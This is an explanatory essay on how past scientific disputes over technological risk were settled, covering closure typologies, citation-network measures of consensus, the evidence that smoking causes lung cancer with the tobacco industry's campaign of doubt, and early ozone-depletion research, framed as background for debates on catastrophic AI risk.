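# How Scientific Disputes over Technological Risk Were Settled, and What That Suggests about AI

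## What does it mean to settle a dispute over technological risk?

A dispute over technological risk is a disagreement among scientists about whether a technology can do serious harm, how likely the harm is, or how bad it would be. Such disputes have become common since the mid-twentieth century. Some ended within a few years, while others continued after the people who began them had died. One of the newest is about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence causes death or loss of human control on a global scale. People on both sides of that dispute cite older cases as precedents, and six of those cases are documented well enough to compare.

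| Dispute | Claim at issue | First raised | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Cigarettes cause lung cancer | 1950 in the first large studies, with earlier suspicions | Specialists and health authorities accept it |
| Ozone depletion | Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the layer of ozone that blocks ultraviolet light | 1974 | Specialists accept it, and a treaty of 1987 led governments to phase the gases out |
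| Climate sensitivity | The Earth's surface eventually warms by a certain amount if carbon dioxide in the air doubles; the dispute is over how much | 1896 | Specialists agree that the warming is substantial, but the range is still wide |
| Nuclear winter | Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill the planet | 1982–83 | Open: researchers still disagree about how severe the cooling would be |
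| Recombinant DNA | Microbes carrying genes from other species could escape from laboratories and cause disease | 1973–74 | The work is routine under safety rules, and the general alarm has faded |
| Particle colliders | A collider could create something that destroys the Earth | 1999, in its best-known form | Official reviews found no danger and the machines ran; some still question how much such reviews can prove |

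Climate sensitivity is a number, whereas the other claims are essentially yes-or-no questions. Specialists can keep arguing about the number long after they agree that it is well above zero.

A few technical terms recur in these disputes. *Relative risk* is the share of exposed people who suffer a harm divided by the share of unexposed people who do. If 20 in 1,000 users of a substance fall ill, and 2 in 1,000 non-users do, the relative risk is 10. A high relative risk does not prove that the substance is to blame, because a *confounder*, a third factor linked to both the exposure and the harm, could explain why they go together. For example, if coffee drinkers smoke more than other people, coffee will seem to cause lung cancer even if it doesn't.

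When a feared event has never happened, researchers cannot count its victims. They can look for a *natural analogue*, something in nature similar enough to the event to test predictions about it. A volcanic eruption that dims the sun, for example, can serve as an analogue for the smoke of burning cities. Researchers also rely on calculations, which are subject to *model uncertainty*, or doubt about whether the theory or calculation is right, as distinct from doubt about the numbers that go into it. Better measurements make those numbers more certain but may not reduce model uncertainty.

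Governments that need an answer before a dispute is settled often turn to an *assessment panel*, a group of experts appointed to review the evidence and report what it supports. *Expert elicitation* is a structured survey in which specialists give probabilities or ranges and do not have to agree.

### Specialists, authorities and the public

People who call a dispute settled may mean that the specialists agree, that an authority such as a regulator or a court has decided, or that the public accepts the answer. People arguing about risk often switch between these meanings, which causes confusion because any one of them can be true without the others.

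In a 1995 survey of research on controversies, Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards describe the dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. Most specialists had come to support fluoridation four decades earlier, and the main American authorities, the United States Public Health Service and the American Dental Association, had backed it since the early 1950s. Local citizens' groups, supported by a minority of scientists and dentists, kept fighting it. They argued partly about health hazards, which research could in principle address, and partly about whether a government may medicate people through the water supply, which trials of fluoride's effect on children's teeth could not settle.

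### How disputes end

The end of a scientific dispute is usually called *closure*, whether it comes through evidence, an official decision, or loss of interest. According to Vallverdú's *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (2005), research on closure got its main push from an American project that ran from 1978 to 1982 and involved more than thirty scholars. Engelhardt and Caplan collected the results in *Scientific controversies* (1987), and two of the book's contributors drew up classifications that later writers have built on.

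The philosopher Ernan McMullin sorted the endings of disputes by their cause. In *resolution*, evidence and argument end the dispute. In *closure*, a word McMullin used more narrowly than most, something outside the science, such as a new law, ends it. In *abandonment*, the participants lose interest or die, and no one pursues the question any more.

Tom Beauchamp, another philosopher, listed five ways a dispute can end. It can end by sound argument, which is close to McMullin's resolution. It can end by consensus, when the participants accept that the results in hand are good enough, though no single argument is decisive. It can end by procedure, when someone completes a series of steps designed beforehand to end it, though the losing side may not accept the outcome. Negotiation ends a dispute when the parties strike a bargain that suits their interests, scientific and otherwise. A dispute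 dies a natural death when researchers move on to newer problems and leave the old one unanswered. In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), Beauchamp warns that the word "closure" covers both endings that reach a final resolution and endings that stop short of resolution or truth.

The end of a dispute over technological risk does not necessarily show whether the technology is dangerous. People learn a great deal about the danger if a sound argument ended the dispute, but almost nothing if the dispute simply faded away.

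Several disputes in the history of saccharin, which Vallverdú traces from its discovery in 1878 to around 2000, ended in ways that gave little information about the risk. European governments that depended on sugar revenue banned saccharin as unhealthy. They allowed it during both world wars, when sugar ran short, but bans returned between the wars. In 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration banned another synthetic sweetener, cyclamate, on evidence of tumours in rats. The experiment had used the ten-to-one mixture of cyclamate and saccharin found in diet drinks, not cyclamate alone. Within 72 hours the Swedish and Finnish authorities were preparing their own bans without having run any tests, while cyclamate stayed on sale in Spain. Vallverdú calls the Swedish and Finnish response "mimetic" closure, in which one agency accepts another's finding as a sound argument without checking it.

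The sociologist Allan Mazur considered a public scientific controversy closed once a political position had won, whether or not the scientists had finished debating it. Vallverdú objects that schemes like McMullin's are too simple, because a large controversy is made up of smaller ones. Researchers, official evaluators, policy-makers and civil society can each disagree within their own group or with other groups, which makes fifteen possible combinations of disputants, and these disputes need not all end at the same time or in the same way.

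Historians can also disagree about which kind of ending a dispute had. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and the surgeon Ewan Cameron maintained that vitamin C in doses of ten grams or more a day could control or relieve cancer. Specialists at the Mayo Clinic ran two randomised trials, in 1979 and 1985, and found no benefit. The dispute seems to have been settled by sound argument. But Martin and Richards also describe how a constructivist sociologist, who explains accepted and rejected beliefs by the same social causes, would tell the story. In that version, the Mayo researchers designed the trials around their own ideas of how a cancer drug should work, and the dispute ended because the profession denied Pauling a platform and blocked further trials.

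The two accounts are more compatible than they look. A negative trial is still evidence even if the losing side was not heard fairly, though how strong that evidence is depends on whether the trial tested what Pauling had proposed. Still, anyone who says a dispute ended through "sound argument" is making a judgement about the science, often with the winners' help.

### Measuring agreement without asking experts

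The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman looked for a way to avoid relying on that judgement, since the experts asked whether a question is settled may be the ones disputing it. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), they looked instead at who cites whom. They reasoned that a divided field splits into camps that mostly cite their own members, and that the split matters less as agreement forms.

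In some disputes, such as the one over dietary salt, the two sides rely on different studies. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* reports that researchers found "two almost distinct and disparate lines of scholarship" in that dispute, one supporting and one disputing the benefit of eating less salt.

Shwed and Bearman began with a keyword search for every paper on a claim. For the claim that ultraviolet light causes cancer, they combined words for sunlight and tanning with words for tumours. They then linked the papers by their citations and tracked how the network changed over time. An algorithm sorted each period's papers into groups whose members cited one another more than they cited outsiders. A score called *modularity* measures how sharply the papers divide into these groups. It is the share of citations that stay inside the groups, minus the share that would stay inside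 if the papers cited one another at random.

Suppose a field consists of two camps of equal size that never cite each other. All citations stay within a camp, whereas only half would if citations were random, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The score drops to 0.4 if 10% of citations go to the other camp, and to 0.05 if 45% do, by which point the camps have almost disappeared. *Clusters*, a set of slides for a sociology course, uses 0.5 to illustrate rivalry and 0.05 to illustrate consensus. The score also depends on the size of the network, so Shwed and Bearman scaled it by the logarithm of the number of papers. They took a score that falls and then stays low as the sign of consensus.

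A low score does not show what the consensus is. In *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, adams and Light (2015) applied the method to 19,430 publications, but they had to read the most-cited tenth of the papers from four periods to find out what the field had agreed on. They also found that consensus appeared to arrive later the more narrowly they drew the sample around the papers cited in court briefs and a medical statement.

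Shwed and Bearman describe three patterns. In a *spiral* pattern, researchers soon settle an early dispute and move on to new questions the answer raised, as in climate research. In a *cyclical* pattern, they keep returning to the same question, as in research on smoking in the 1950s. In a *flat* pattern, they focus on answering outside critics whose objections have no scientific bearing, as in research on the supposed link between vaccines and autism.

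Shwed and Bearman found little scientific dispute over climate but a great deal of social dispute. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* likewise reports surveys showing a gap between the scientific consensus on global warming and American public opinion. However, Shwed and Bearman tested only the claim that human activity changes the climate. Agreement on that claim is little evidence of agreement on climate sensitivity, which is a separate question.

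For smoking, the project's grant report, on the funding database Grantome, describes unexpectedly high contestation in the 1970s, well after the first large studies. The researchers traced this through interviews to scientists who were trying to develop a safer cigarette. By this measure, the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, in 1964, came out before the literature had settled. On climate change, adams and Light note that the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' assessment panel, followed the steep fall in the climate score, and that the panel's 2007 report came long after consensus. So an authority may reach a conclusion before specialists agree, or well afterwards.

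That reading holds only if the score measures disagreement. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) argued in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* that it does not. Scientists sometimes cite a paper to attack it, and the method counts these citations as friendly links. When they extended the method to allow for hostile citations, even a small proportion of these changed the groups significantly. Without that correction, they argued, the groups are specialised subfields rather than rival camps. They also doubted that a missing citation signals disagreement, since two researchers may not cite each other simply because they work on different things.

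Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the role of the groups in the procedure. They added that the proposed remedy would defeat the procedure's purpose, which was to do without expert judgement, because deciding which citations are hostile takes expertise.

The second half of the reply is right about the drawbacks of the remedy, but it does not show that the original measure works. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* notes that hostile citations are fairly frequent. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of HIV research that linked papers by their shared references, found that modularity dropped sharply after two journals began to label their articles by discipline. The new labels are unlikely to have changed anyone's mind about the virus. The smoking result may have a similar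 problem. A chemist looking for a safer cigarette has presumably accepted that ordinary ones are dangerous, so the split of the 1970s may reflect a new speciality rather than real doubt about cancer.

The method also needs a large literature. adams and Light left out the earliest years of their field because a handful of papers could change the score a lot. Few papers have been written about the feared dangers of colliders, so a citation score would be of little use there, and anyone who wants to know where that dispute stands has to read the arguments.

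## How was it established that smoking causes lung cancer?

There are thousands of papers on smoking, far more than on collider risk, but none reports the most direct test of whether smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers would randomly assign half of a large group of teenagers to smoke for forty years and the other half to avoid tobacco, then count the lung cancers in each half. Chance would spread every other cause of cancer about evenly between the halves, so a large difference could only come from smoking. No one could do this to people, so researchers had to rule out the other explanations one at a time.

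Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947 (Doll and Hill, 1950, *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*). Some pathologists attributed the rise to better diagnosis, but deaths from cancers of the airways had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities, which suggested that much of the increase was real. The main suspected causes were cigarettes and air pollution from car exhaust, tarred roads and coal fires. Two small German studies, published in 1939 and 1943, had pointed to cigarettes, but according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, scientists writing in English rarely cited them until much later.

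### Two studies of 1950

In 1950 five research teams published case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) describes how the largest American study began. Ernst Wynder, a medical student, had watched the autopsy of a man with lung cancer, whose widow said he had smoked two packs a day. Wynder started interviewing patients and got the support of Evarts Graham, a distinguished chest surgeon and heavy smoker who at first saw no need for the study.

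Wynder and Graham concentrated on 605 men with lung cancers other than adenocarcinoma. Only 1.3% of these men had averaged less than one cigarette a day over the previous twenty years, compared with an estimated 14.6% of other male hospital patients of the same ages. Among the men with lung cancer, 51.2% had smoked more than 20 a day, compared with 19.1% of the other patients.

Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, ran the British study from 1948. Twenty London hospitals told them about new cancer patients, and hospital social workers interviewed 709 people with lung cancer. For each one they also interviewed a patient without cancer, of the same sex and similar age and usually in the same hospital. Doll and Hill counted as a smoker anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. The men divided as follows:

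| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| 649 men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| 649 men with other diseases | 622 | 27 |

These figures give an *odds ratio*, but not anyone's risk of lung cancer, because Doll and Hill chose how many people with and without the disease to include. The odds that a man with lung cancer was a smoker were 647 to 2, or about 324 to 1. For the other men they were 622 to 27, or about 23 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 14. When a disease is rare, people without it are nearly the whole population, so the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. Doll and Hill did not do this calculation, since the statistician Jerome Cornfield did not publish the reasoning behind it until 1951. Wynder and Graham's percentages give a ratio of about 13, though Thun puts it at nearly 7.

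The ratio of 14 depends heavily on there being only two non-smokers among the cancer patients. If there had been four, the ratio would have been 7. The amount smoked was therefore at least as important as the comparison between smokers and non-smokers. Among the male smokers, 26.0% of those with lung cancer had smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without.

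Doll and Hill also checked whether their interviewers had biased the result. The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had cancer, and might have pressed them harder about smoking. But 209 patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. Their recorded smoking matched that of the other patients without lung cancer, not that of the patients who had it, so the interviewers' expectations could not have produced the result.

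That left the possibility that something else caused both the smoking and the cancer. Doll and Hill wrote that they could not think of any such common cause, and concluded that smoking was an important factor in the disease. This was the weakest step in their argument, because their failure to think of one was not strong evidence that none existed.

### Following healthy people forward

Few doctors or scientists were convinced. Most of them smoked, as Thun points out, and case-control studies were unfamiliar. There were also reasonable objections to these studies, since sick people may remember their habits differently from healthy people, and hospital patients may not be typical of the population. A *cohort study* avoids both problems by recording people's exposures and then following them to see who falls ill.

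In late 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to Britain's doctors, who were easy to trace through the medical register. Of those who replied, 34,439 were men (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005, *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking*). When Doll and Hill published their first results in 1954, 36 of the men they were following had died of lung cancer, and all 36 had smoked.

In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society enrolled 187,783 men aged 50 to 69 in early 1952 and followed them for 44 months. Men who had never smoked died of lung cancer at a rate of 12.8 per 100,000 a year. The rate was 127.2 for men who had smoked only cigarettes, about 10 times as high.

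The study of British doctors continued for fifty years, and Doll, Richard Peto and colleagues published the fifty-year results in 2004. Lifelong non-smokers died of lung cancer at a rate of 17 per 100,000 a year. The rate was 131 for men smoking up to 14 cigarettes a day, 233 for those smoking 15 to 24, and 417 for those smoking 25 or more. Smokers died about ten years younger than non-smokers on average. Men who stopped at 60 regained about three of those years, and men who stopped at 30 regained nearly all of them.

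Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, argued that cohort studies could also mislead, because the people who agree to take part are not typical. For example, if non-smokers who were already ill tended to stay out of a study, the non-smokers who joined would be unusually healthy, and smoking would seem more dangerous than it was. The effect of such a bias should fade as people who were healthy when they joined become ill. But in several of the studies the gap between smokers and non-smokers grew over time, especially for lung cancer.

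Berkson also found it suspicious that smoking seemed to be linked to so many different diseases, which might mean that smokers were less healthy in general. The fifty-year results are evidence against that explanation. Doll and colleagues grouped thirteen types of cancer for which there had been little or no consistent evidence of a link to smoking. These cancers caused 638 deaths among the doctors, and as a group they showed no relation to smoking. If smokers were less healthy in general, they should have had more of these cancers too.

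### Fisher's objections

The most formidable critic was Ronald Fisher, a leading geneticist who had founded much of modern statistics and introduced random assignment, which the smoking studies lacked. He smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, but his arguments, published mostly in 1957 and 1958, deserve an answer regardless of his motives.

Fisher's main point was that genes may influence whether people choose to smoke. If the same genes also made people prone to lung cancer, smokers would get more of it even if cigarettes were harmless. Fisher collected data on twins and found that 33 of 51 identical pairs had the same smoking habits, compared with only 11 of 31 fraternal pairs. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so this was reasonable evidence that genes affect smoking. Fisher had no comparable evidence that these genes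 cause cancer. But no one could rule this out either, and Fisher thought that ruling it out was the job of those who claimed to have found a cause.

The data on inhaling were a more direct challenge. If smoke causes lung cancer, smokers who inhale should get it more often. When Doll and Hill asked about this in 1950, they found that among smokers, 61.6% of the lung cancer patients said they inhaled, against 67.2% of the comparison patients. Taken at face value, these percentages mean that inhaling lowered the odds of lung cancer by about a fifth. Doll and Hill themselves called the result anomalous. The gap disappeared when they compared the lung cancer patients with all their other patients and adjusted for age and sex, but inhaling still made no difference, although the theory predicted a large effect.

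Fisher also argued that, over the previous decades, smoking had increased more among women than among men, while lung cancer had increased more among men.

The inhaling problem shrank as more data came in. By 1964 four later studies of men had found that lung cancer patients were more likely to inhale than other smokers. In one of them, which took account of the amount smoked, the difference was small among the heaviest smokers. So what smokers say about inhaling may be a poor guide to how much smoke reaches the places where tumours start. This explanation is plausible, but researchers offered it after the fact, and given the data available in the early 1950s, Fisher was right to press the point.

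The objection about women overlooked how slowly the disease develops. Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, summarises the standard account, in which the rate of lung cancer rises with the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person began to smoke. Someone who has smoked for forty years therefore has 16 to 32 times the rate of someone who has smoked the same amount each day for twenty. Men took up cigarettes in large numbers around the First World War, and women about thirty years later. By the 1950s, few women had smoked for long enough to show the effect, but their rates rose afterwards.

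### Cornfield's inequality

Researchers could not test the gene theory by measuring the gene, because no one had identified it. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues instead asked in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce the whole link between smoking and the disease.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. A share *s* of smokers have the gene, and a smaller share *n* of non-smokers. If people without the gene have a risk of 1, the average risk is 1 + *s*(*k* − 1) among smokers and 1 + *n*(*k* − 1) among non-smokers. A study that knew nothing about the gene would therefore find a relative risk of

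(1 + *s*(*k* − 1)) / (1 + *n*(*k* − 1)).

As *k* grows, this fraction approaches *s*/*n* but never exceeds it. So if the relative risk is 9, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Even if every smoker had it, at most a ninth of non-smokers, or 11%, could have it. The gene itself must also raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold.

These are the most generous limits. If the gene raised the risk twentyfold, no more than about 6% of non-smokers could have it, even if every smoker did. Heavy smokers had a relative risk of about 20 in several studies, which by itself lowers the limit for non-smokers to 5%.

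Fisher's twin data showed that genes have some influence on smoking, but gave no reason to think that a single gene divides smokers from non-smokers almost perfectly and is also more dangerous than almost any known cause of cancer. The abstract of the 1959 paper, quoted in *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer*, says of the hypothetical agent that "no such agent has been found or suggested."

Because of the inequality, anyone who attributed the link to a confounder now had to say how common and how powerful it was. A modest, unspecified difference between smokers and non-smokers was no longer enough. The inequality does not prove that smoking causes cancer, since a strong enough confounder is still logically possible, and a weaker one could account for part of the effect.

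Genes also do not easily explain the rapid rise in lung cancer, because a population's genes barely change within a few decades. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes this rise as the evidence that led researchers to reject Fisher's theory in the 1950s. Fisher could have replied that genes explain why smokers get the disease, while something else explains why it became common. That would require a second unknown cause that spread at about the same time as cigarettes and affected men first.

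Researchers eventually tested Fisher's genetic theory directly on twins. If one identical twin smokes and the other does not, their genes cannot explain a difference in cancer. A 1996 study of such pairs found more lung cancer in the smokers. Stronger evidence came from a 2017 analysis by Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues, who followed about 115,000 twins in the Nordic countries. In identical pairs where only one twin had ever smoked, the smoker's rate of lung cancer was 5.4 times the other twin's (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 14.0). Under Fisher's theory, that ratio should have been about 1. The ratio in fraternal pairs was 5.0.

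Another test compares twins. If lung cancer is mainly genetic, identical twins should both get it more often than fraternal twins do. *Systematic review of the relationship between family history and lung cancer risk* describes a study of almost 16,000 pairs of American veterans. Among identical pairs, both twins died of lung cancer about three times as often as expected by chance, compared with about four times as often among fraternal pairs. Families share smoking habits as well as genes, which may explain why both rates were higher than expected by chance.

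Fisher's genetic explanation was partly right. In 2008, three research teams found variants on chromosome 15 that are linked to both heavier smoking and lung cancer. But each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%, which by Cornfield's inequality is too small an effect to explain smokers' ninefold risk.

### The Surgeon General's committee

By the time Cornfield and colleagues replied to Fisher, several authorities had already accepted the link. In 1957, Britain's Medical Research Council and an American study group set up by the National Cancer Institute and three other bodies both did so, and the Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, said that the evidence increasingly pointed to excessive smoking as one cause of lung cancer. These statements had little effect on smokers. Americans smoked a record 523 billion cigarettes in 1963, according to The Pump Handle's *Public Health Classic*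 (2012).

In 1962 the next Surgeon General, Luther Terry, set up a new assessment panel. *Introduction, Summaries, and Conclusions*, the opening part of the panel's report, describes how he chose the members. Health charities, medical associations, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, drew up a list of more than 150 scientists and physicians. Each organisation could strike off any name without giving a reason, and they were especially careful to remove anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. Terry picked ten of the remaining candidates, including a statistician, a chemist and several pathologists. Donald Shopland, who worked on the report, told the Cancer History Project that many of the ten smoked.

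This procedure excluded nearly everyone who had done research on smoking, so the members had to learn the subject from scratch. But the industry had been able to veto any member, so it could hardly call the panel biased. The panel was not allowed to recommend policy, only to judge whether smoking was harmful and how harmful.

The Surgeon General's committee worked from November 1962 to January 1964 and reviewed more than 7,000 articles with the help of over 150 consultants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. The evidence on lung cancer included 29 case-control studies and seven cohort studies. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* later combined 25 of the case-control studies and got an odds ratio of 5.43, while the committee's own summary of the cohort studies gave a relative risk of 10.8. The case-control figure is probably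 lower partly because many of the hospital patients in the comparison groups had other diseases that smoking causes, which reduced the difference in smoking between them and the cancer patients.

The panel set aside two studies by the American Tobacco Company, which had found no extra deaths among its employees, many of whom smoked heavily. The company had compared them with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and had not recorded which employees smoked.

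In *Criteria for Judgment*, a chapter of its 1964 report, the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health wrote that statistics alone could not establish that an association was causal, and that deciding this was "a matter of judgment". The committee named five criteria and said that none was sufficient by itself.

| Criterion | What it asks | Evidence on smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
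| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | All the case-control studies of men found the association, despite different methods |
| Strength | How large is the relative risk? | About 10 for smokers overall, and 20 or more for heavy smokers in several studies |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with this disease in particular? | Lung cancer was rare in men who had never smoked, but smoking also went with other diseases |
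| Timing | Does the exposure come first? | Most patients had begun to smoke decades before they fell ill |
| Coherence | Does a causal link fit the other known facts? | Risk rose with the amount smoked and was lower in people who had stopped for long enough |

The panel also reviewed laboratory evidence, which was mixed. Wynder and Graham had painted tobacco tar on the skin of mice and produced tumours in about half of them, but nobody had given an animal lung cancer by making it breathe smoke. Autopsies partly made up for this. Oscar Auerbach and colleagues examined the airways of 402 men and looked for patches made up entirely of abnormal cells, which probably turn into cancer in some cases. They found none in men who had never smoked regularly, but found them in 4.3% of the tissue samples from men who smoked one to two packs a day, 11.4% from men who smoked more, and 14.3% from smokers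 who had died of lung cancer.

The panel concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men and that the more limited data on women pointed the same way. It reached this conclusion without knowing the mechanism. Researchers did not show until 1996 that a chemical in tobacco smoke damages p53, a tumour-suppressing gene, at the same places where the gene is often mutated in lung tumours. The panel was too cautious in calling smoking a habit rather than an addiction, and the Surgeon General's office did not correct this until 1988.

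In 1965 Hill gave an address to specialists in occupational medicine that became better known than the panel's criteria. He asked when an association can be judged causal, and listed nine things to consider. *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century* gives them as strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. "Biological gradient" means that more exposure brings more disease. "Experiment" includes checking whether the disease becomes rarer after exposure stops, as when smokers quit.

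Hill said that the items on his list were not "hard and fast rules of evidence" (quoted in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*), though teachers often present the list as a test to pass. He also thought that the evidence needed for action depends on the consequences of the action. Slight evidence of harm might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up something they enjoyed, such as cigarettes.

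### What the tobacco industry delayed

In December 1953, after newspapers reported the experiments on mice, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met at a New York hotel and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It said that there was no proof that cigarettes cause lung cancer, that authorities disagreed about the cause, and that the companies would fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

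The claim about proof was defensible on that date, because neither of the large cohort studies had reported results. It became much less defensible over the next few years, but the companies kept repeating it. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and made Clarence Little, a well-known geneticist, its scientific director. The committee gave grants to independent scientists, many of whom did respectable work on cancer in general. Meanwhile, Little kept telling the public that the case was open. He objected that Hammond and Horn had not considered personality or previous infections (Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, *Diagnosis*, 2022).

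In 1958 three scientists from British tobacco companies toured American laboratories and manufacturers and reported privately that, with one exception, everyone they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1969 an executive at the manufacturer Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product", because it was the best way to compete with what the public had heard about the health evidence.

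These documents became public through lawsuits. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to release internal records, and to close the Tobacco Institute and the research body that had grown out of Little's committee. The federal government sued separately under a racketeering law, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

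The campaign probably had little effect on specialists. They had resisted the early studies before it began, largely because most of them smoked and distrusted the method, and they accepted the link within a few years of the cohort results. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* says that scientists considered the link proven by 1954, which seems a little early given how serious the argument still was. The British visitors' report suggests that agreement was nearly complete by 1958, although citation networks show that divisions lasted much longer. A few dissenters remained, including Berkson, who never accepted the evidence, and the British scientist P. R. J. Burch, who in 1975 still claimed that smoking was not the main cause of lung cancer.

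Practising doctors took longer to be convinced. In a 1960 American Cancer Society survey, only about a third of American doctors agreed that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer, and 43% smoked regularly. The public also lagged behind. In Gallup polls cited by the National Library of Medicine, 44% of Americans believed that smoking causes cancer in 1958, and 78% did in 1968. No one can say how much sooner opinion would have moved without the companies' campaign, since smokers had their own reasons not to believe the news. But the companies were paying to reach this audience, and many people who heard that scientists were divided had no way to check.

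The longest delays were legal. Congress required a health warning on cigarette packets in 1965, but the industry's lobbyists secured the mild wording that smoking "may be hazardous" and a ban on stronger warnings from the states. Cigarette advertisements stayed on American television until January 1971, and Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco until 2009. In court, the companies argued that no one had proved the danger and also that smokers had always known about it. No individual smoker collected damages until 2001. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, but they appealed over the wording for years, and the first corrections did not appear in newspapers until November 2017.

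## Why did ozone research first mislead and then settle the dispute?

Researchers on smoking were trying to explain deaths that had already happened, but the dispute over the ozone layer began with a prediction of harm that no one had observed. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were rising into the stratosphere, the layer of air from about 15 to 50 kilometres up, and would destroy part of the ozone there. Over the next ten years chemists measured the reactions more accurately, and the predicted loss doubled and then shrank to a few per cent. In 1985 British scientists reported that far more ozone than that was already disappearing over Antarctica every spring.

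The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that a 1% loss of ozone lets in about 2% more ultraviolet light. It also cited a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that each 1% loss would cause another 12,000 to 30,000 cases of skin cancer.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs react with almost nothing, which is why manufacturers valued them and also why they reach the stratosphere. As the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon explains in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (1999), CFCs barely dissolve in rain, and nothing in the lower air, the soil or the sea breaks them down. Winds spread them around the world, and rising air in the tropics carries some into the stratosphere. There, high-energy ultraviolet light that does not reach the ground breaks them apart and frees their chlorine.

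Sunlight breaks down CFCs in the upper stratosphere, but only about a tenth of the lower atmosphere passes through there every five years. Most of a given release of CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, therefore takes about fifty years to break down. The damage would last for decades even if factories stopped making CFCs at once, so governments that waited to see it before acting would be acting late.

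Sunlight creates ozone as well as destroying it. As Rowland describes in *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (2006), ultraviolet light splits ordinary oxygen molecules (O₂) into single atoms (O), and each atom joins another O₂ to form ozone (O₃). Sunlight also splits ozone, but the freed atom usually finds another O₂ within seconds and the ozone re-forms. Ozone disappears for good when a free atom hits an ozone molecule and the two turn into ordinary oxygen. Chlorine offers a faster route to the same result:

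Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, a free oxygen atom takes the oxygen from the ClO, leaving the chlorine atom free to start again. Together, the two steps turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. Chlorine is therefore a *catalyst*, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. Ralph Cicerone, in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the Academy's 1982 report, shows that if a catalyst completes 10,000 rounds, one part per billion of it can control the amount of another substance present at ten parts per million.

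The rounds stop when chlorine forms a *reservoir*, a compound that does not attack ozone. The two main ones are hydrochloric acid (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which forms when chlorine monoxide meets nitrogen dioxide. Much of the later argument was about how much chlorine stays in these reservoirs.

Researchers soon found support for parts of the hypothesis. In August 1972 a burst of protons from the sun produced nitric oxide high above the polar regions. Nitric oxide catalyses the destruction of ozone, as chlorine was thought to, and satellite instruments recorded a fall in ozone that lasted several weeks. The fall agreed well with calculations at most heights. Balloon instruments later detected chlorine monoxide. By 1982 Cicerone saw no serious doubt that chlorine was attacking ozone strongly at about 40 kilometres.

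Sceptics objected that volcanoes and sea spray also release chlorine, but most of it is in forms that dissolve in water, and rain washes these out before they rise very high. Researchers who sampled air entering the stratosphere in 1992 found about 3.0 parts per billion of chlorine from CFCs and only 0.5 to 0.6 from methyl chloride, the only carbon compound that carries much natural chlorine that high. The amount of hydrogen fluoride higher up also matched the amount expected from the breakdown of CFCs, which contain fluorine.

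### Forecasts that doubled and then collapsed

Estimating how much ozone would disappear was much harder. The National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, appointed assessment panels that reported in 1976, 1979, 1982 and 1984. According to *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), the 1976 panel put the eventual loss at 7.5% and the 1979 panel put it at 16.5%. The 1979 panel expected half of that loss within thirty years. In 1982 Cicerone estimated a loss of perhaps 6%. The Council's main report that year, *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), drew on an international workshop that estimated 5 to 9%. The 1984 panel estimated 2 to 4%.

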